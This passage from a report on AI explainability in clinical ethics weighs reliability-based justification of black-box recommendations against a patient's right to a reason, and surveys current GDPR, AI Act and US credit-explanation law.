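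A doctor who reads only one file can also miss disagreement among her colleagues. Suppose again that the hospital has 25 past cases involving doubt and a burdensome treatment, and that 13 teams accepted the refusal while 12 tried again. A file from either group would look like a clear precedent. Reading all 25 at five minutes each would take about two hours, but the doctor could see from one line with the two totals that her colleagues were almost evenly split. A retrieved case therefore helps her check an answer mainly when the screen also shows what teams decided in similar cases.

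A hospital could test whether showing doctors a past case helps them before relying on it. It could give doctors realistic files and plant mistakes in some of the system's inputs, for example by recording doubt that a patient understood what they were refusing when the notes make clear that they did. Some doctors would see no recommendation, some only the recommendation, and some the recommendation with a past case. If doctors who saw the past case caught fewer of the planted mistakes than those who saw only the recommendation, the hospital should not show it, even if the doctors liked having it.

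## Whether a recommendation needs reasons to be justified

If a hospital found a system's explanations useless, it could stop showing them and rely on the system's test results. The doctor would see only "try again" and a note that the system had done well in trials. Some philosophers think good test results can justify relying on a system that nobody understands. Others think the hospital would still owe the patient a reason.

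### Aspirin and black boxes

According to the argument from reliability, a doctor can rely on a neural network that has passed testing, even if it cannot explain its recommendations. Doctors already rely on some drugs this way. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilize mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Their justification is that patients do better on these drugs. A hospital can test a neural network similarly, by comparing its outputs with what later happens to patients.

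Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes the philosopher Alex London's 2019 warning that putting explainability ahead of accuracy can leave diseases undiagnosed and expose patients to unnecessary tests.

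Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more detailed version called computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors are justified in believing a program's chemotherapy dose if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable:

- comparisons of its output with known solutions and experimental data
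- checks on whether its results come from the core of the model or from a poor simplification
- its record of success and failure in use
- the judgment of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't replace this evidence. If a second program draws a heatmap to explain the first, the doctor needs grounds for believing the heatmap, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect. This objection is fair against post-hoc explanations, some of which barely change when researchers randomize the network's weights. It is much weaker against the hospital's persuasion rule, which has two conditions and needs no second program to explain it.

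Their position on transparency is not entirely clear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the article presents reliability as not requiring transparency, but elsewhere calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability.

Experts also need to know some of a program's reasons to judge it. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would fail Durán and Jongsma's standard, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. The experts can reject this program because they know it uses faces. If a program took in a patient's entire medical record, they would first have to find out which parts affected its output.

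### Which patients the tests covered

A program's test record is evidence of how well it works under the conditions of the test. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so when their scans are unclear, the program correctly leans towards a serious diagnosis. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the program still leans the same way and may now overdiagnose people from that area.

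The hospital might not notice, because if a surgeon removes a tumor that would never have caused harm, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomized trials would reveal this kind of overtreatment. A defender of the reliability argument can accept this demand for better tests. But it weakens the comparison with aspirin, because aspirin works the same way every year, while many programs change as they receive new data. An explanation could also help, because a doctor who saw that the patient's address had raised the score might know that the factory had closed.

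Even when conditions haven't changed, an average success rate may not show how reliable a system is for a particular patient. Suppose a network that predicts serious harm was right about 980 of 1,000 test patients, and the 20 it got wrong were the only ones with kidney disease. The hospital can truthfully advertise a success rate of 98%, but the test results give a patient with kidney disease a reason to ignore the network.

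The hospital should publish a separate rate for each group. But this patient may also be 85, diabetic and recovering from surgery, and the test may have included nobody like her. Drug trials have the same gap, but a doctor who knows how a drug works can sometimes infer how it might affect a patient unlike those in the trial. If the kidneys clear the drug from the body, for example, a patient with failing kidneys may need a smaller dose. A doctor can't reason this way about a network she doesn't understand, or about a rule that came without its justification, like MYCIN's on tetracycline.

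The argument also assumes that more accurate advice leads to better decisions. Buijsman cites an experiment in which recruiters with a more accurate system made worse choices than recruiters with a less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. A hospital should therefore test the doctor and the system together, though the experiment doesn't show that explanations would have helped.

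### From a prediction to an action

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable output is enough to justify an action. They describe a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Doctors who believe the prediction can still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

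This leaves black boxes the sensible role of supplying predictions, while doctors and patients decide how to act on them. To protect the patient's choice, Durán and Jongsma suggest that a system should rank several suitable treatments, with information about their risks and side effects, instead of recommending one. In their view, the threat to autonomy comes from giving the patient no choice, and would exist even if the system were transparent.

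Véliz and colleagues doubt that predictions can be fully separated from value judgments. If a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can tell how it weighs pain against a longer life. A ranked list of treatments has the same problem, since some criterion put one treatment above another. Even a diagnosis can depend on someone's idea of a normal body.

In the invented case, a network could estimate h, the likelihood of serious harm without treatment, and the hospital could check its estimates against what happened to untreated patients. The recommendation "Try again" already includes a judgment about how much danger justifies how much pressure, and the hospital can't check that judgment this way.

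### What the patient can do with a reason

The opposing argument starts from the person affected by the decision. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. A dismissed teacher needed to find out whether the model was right about her, and better test results would have shown only that it was usually right.

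Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their behavior around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This ability matters most in institutions that people can't reasonably avoid and in which some people have power over others. A hospital seems to qualify, at least for someone too ill to go elsewhere.

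She distinguishes two kinds of explanation that such a person needs. A causal explanation helps them plan by describing what people generally have to do to get a given result. A normative explanation, which this report calls a justification, helps them object by giving the rule and the main reasons for it. For the invented patient, the justification might be "we try again when serious harm is likely and we doubt that the patient understood, because people sometimes change their minds once they understand". The patient could reply that she did understand, or that staff have already explained the treatment four times.

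Evidence of a problem may not be enough to challenge a decision without the reasons behind it. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Without the employer's reason for using the test, they would probably not know there was anything to challenge.

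Sometimes it is enough to explain a system's general method, without describing one person's case. An Australian program estimated people's income in each two-week period by dividing their yearly income evenly, then looked for welfare payments that seemed too high. Suppose someone earned $2,000 in each of 13 periods and nothing in the other 13. The program would assign her $1,000 in every period, so she would seem to have claimed too much while out of work. Once the method became public, people could see why their debt notices were wrong and correct them.

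Vredenburgh argues that explanations like this would not be too burdensome, partly because institutions could keep their complex models and explain them through simpler ones that give similar outputs. This may be too optimistic, because a simpler model can produce the same recommendations as a network for different reasons, and she also holds that false explanations are useless or harmful. Her proposal to give the people affected free expert advisers would help with complicated rules, but an adviser can't explain a network that nobody understands. When a high-stakes decision could harm someone or deny them an entitlement, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to meet the rules.

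*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming article, argues that no such right exists in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz make a narrower objection. They argue that explanations that help people stand up for themselves must be true and independently checkable, and that in some fields this conflicts with making good decisions. They mean decisions whose criteria people have to discover as they go. A doctor who could consider only the three features on the hospital's list would have a reason anyone could check, but she would have to ignore the four earlier conversations.

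Cordasco and Véliz still think that institutions sometimes owe people detailed explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. Their objection is a good reason not to confine doctors to criteria written in advance. It is a weaker reason to let a doctor give no explanation afterwards, since she can tell the patient what she noticed even if it wasn't among those criteria.

### No answer key

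Both the reliability argument and this last objection assume that someone can tell which decisions were better. When a program looks for tumors, pathologists can examine the tissue and supply the right answers. Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, explain why right answers were harder to find for METHAD, their adviser on clinical ethics. Ethical questions rarely have answers that everyone accepts as objectively correct, so Meier and Hein used decisions by clinical ethics committees as the best available substitute. They acknowledge that those decisions aren't morally objective either.

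Suppose the hospital's system agrees with its committee 95% of the time. If the committee has always been too quick to press older patients, the system will be too, and copying that mistake will raise its score. Retesting won't reveal the mistake, because the committee's own decisions are used as the correct answers.

Agreement with a committee still has some value. Patients often follow the advice of people they consider wise, and a system that reliably reproduced good advice would be useful when no ethicist is available. But the hospital needs some reason to think the committee's advice is good. It can judge aspirin by how patients fared, but it has to judge the committee's advice mainly by the reasons the members gave and how those reasons stood up to criticism. The authority of the test record therefore depends on reasoning that the system may not have reproduced.

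The same problem arises in court. Researchers can check a prediction of reoffending against later arrests, though arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. They have no similar way to check whether a defendant deserves four years in prison instead of two. A program that predicted judges' sentences perfectly would show what judges do, but a defendant who thinks judges are too harsh would have just as much reason to complain. She can challenge a judge's reasons on appeal, but she can't do that if all she has is a program's success rate.

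The demand for reasons is therefore strongest for outputs like "try again" and weaker for an estimate of danger that the hospital can test. A patient might reasonably prefer that such an estimate come from an accurate black box than from a readable model that makes more mistakes. She would still want to know that the hospital had used the black box, and to be able to question its input data.

### A double standard?

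According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) reject the assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. People can't inspect their own brains, so a doctor's account of her choice may be a reconstruction. If a hospital accepts that account, it seems unfair to require a machine's explanation to describe its true mechanism.

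Dorobantu and Wilks (2019), in *Moral Orthoses*, start from the idea that human decisions are opaque. They draw on the philosopher John Gray, who thinks that people act without first calculating ethical rules or consequences, contrary to what ethics textbooks assume. Dorobantu and Wilks separate making an ethical decision from explaining one, and propose a program that would work alongside a person or a machine and offer possible explanations of what they did. They call the program a moral orthosis, after the medical term for an external support such as a brace, and compare it to the courts, which look for the best explanation of a defendant's behavior.

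In court, though, an explanation can be contested. Each side can call witnesses, and the defense can argue for a different account. Dorobantu and Wilks accept that any behavior will always have alternative explanations, so if an orthosis's explanation couldn't be contested in a similar way, it could easily be plausible but wrong, like those from the program at the start of this report that had learned its reasons from doctors' notes.

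One reply to the charge of a double standard is to hold people and machines to the same standard. If human officials are opaque, that may be a good reason to demand more from them too. Vredenburgh's right to explanation covers bureaucracies run entirely by people, and she opens her article with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is accused of.

Another reply is that a stated reason can matter even if it did not cause the decision. A doctor who tells a patient "I doubt that you understood" commits herself to a claim. The patient can show that she did understand, and if the doctor then refuses to reconsider, her colleagues can ask why. The doctor also has to treat the next patient consistently or explain the difference. If a network's output comes with a written explanation, nobody is committed to that explanation unless a person adopts it.

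A network is easier to examine than a doctor in one respect, because a hospital can change one fact in a file and run the network again, but it can't make a doctor forget the patient and decide afresh. But one network may advise fifty hospitals. A second opinion may reveal a single doctor's bias, while a second hospital using the same network would get the same advice.

Buijsman's proposal avoids much of this dispute because he wants people to be able to explain the final decision. He would avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs, but he would allow opaque systems to support someone who can explain the decision without referring to them. In the hospital, a network could search the notes and flag the two pages on which the patient asked about blindness. The doctor would read those pages, talk to the patient and decide. She could then justify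 her decision by what the patient had said, with little need to explain how the network found the pages. The hospital would still need to test the network, because it might have missed a third page.

### What the law requires now

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people generally have a right to contest them. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disputed whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation.

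The EU Court of Justice largely settled that dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but not to give her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs her interests against the company's.

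The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. The ruling doesn't obviously help the invented patient, because a doctor makes the final decision. But in 2023 the Court ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to the hospital's system if a doctor approved every output without thinking.

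The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the consumer organization BEUC, describes the right as covering decisions based primarily on high-risk AI systems. Under Article 86, the person affected can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and advising on treatment refusals is not obviously one of them.

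Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is less clear whether the delay also covers its right to an explanation. In practice, people may struggle to use the right before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

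Vredenburgh notes that lenders in the United States must give consumers the "principal reasons" for an adverse credit decision. The federal regulation requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders must give these reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the status of any they rely on, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

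The table shows how the three duties apply to the kinds of explanation in this report. It is an interpretation of the rules, and courts have not yet tested most of it.

| Duty | Trace | Cited case | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes for a short rule in plain words; no for a network's calculations | Only if the system used the case to reach its result | Not by itself; the person must learn how her data affected the result |
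| AI Act, Article 86 | Only if it makes the main elements of the decision clear | Possibly, if the organization relied on the case | Not by itself; it leaves out the system's role in the decision |
| US credit refusals | Only if it yields specific reasons | No; another customer's history is not a reason about this applicant | It can help the lender choose the reasons, which the lender must then state in words |

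An attribution score comes closest to meeting the American duty, but it is an unreliable basis for a legal notice. In the invented hospital network, changing the baseline changed whether danger or doubt had the larger SHAP value. A bank that made a similar change could give the same applicant a different principal reason for the same refusal.

The American duty also does not require lenders to give the normative explanation that Vredenburgh wants. A lender can tell an applicant that it refused her because she had lived at her address for too short a time, without telling her why that matters. She can correct an error in the dates, but if they are right, the lender has explained its refusal without giving her a justification to dispute.
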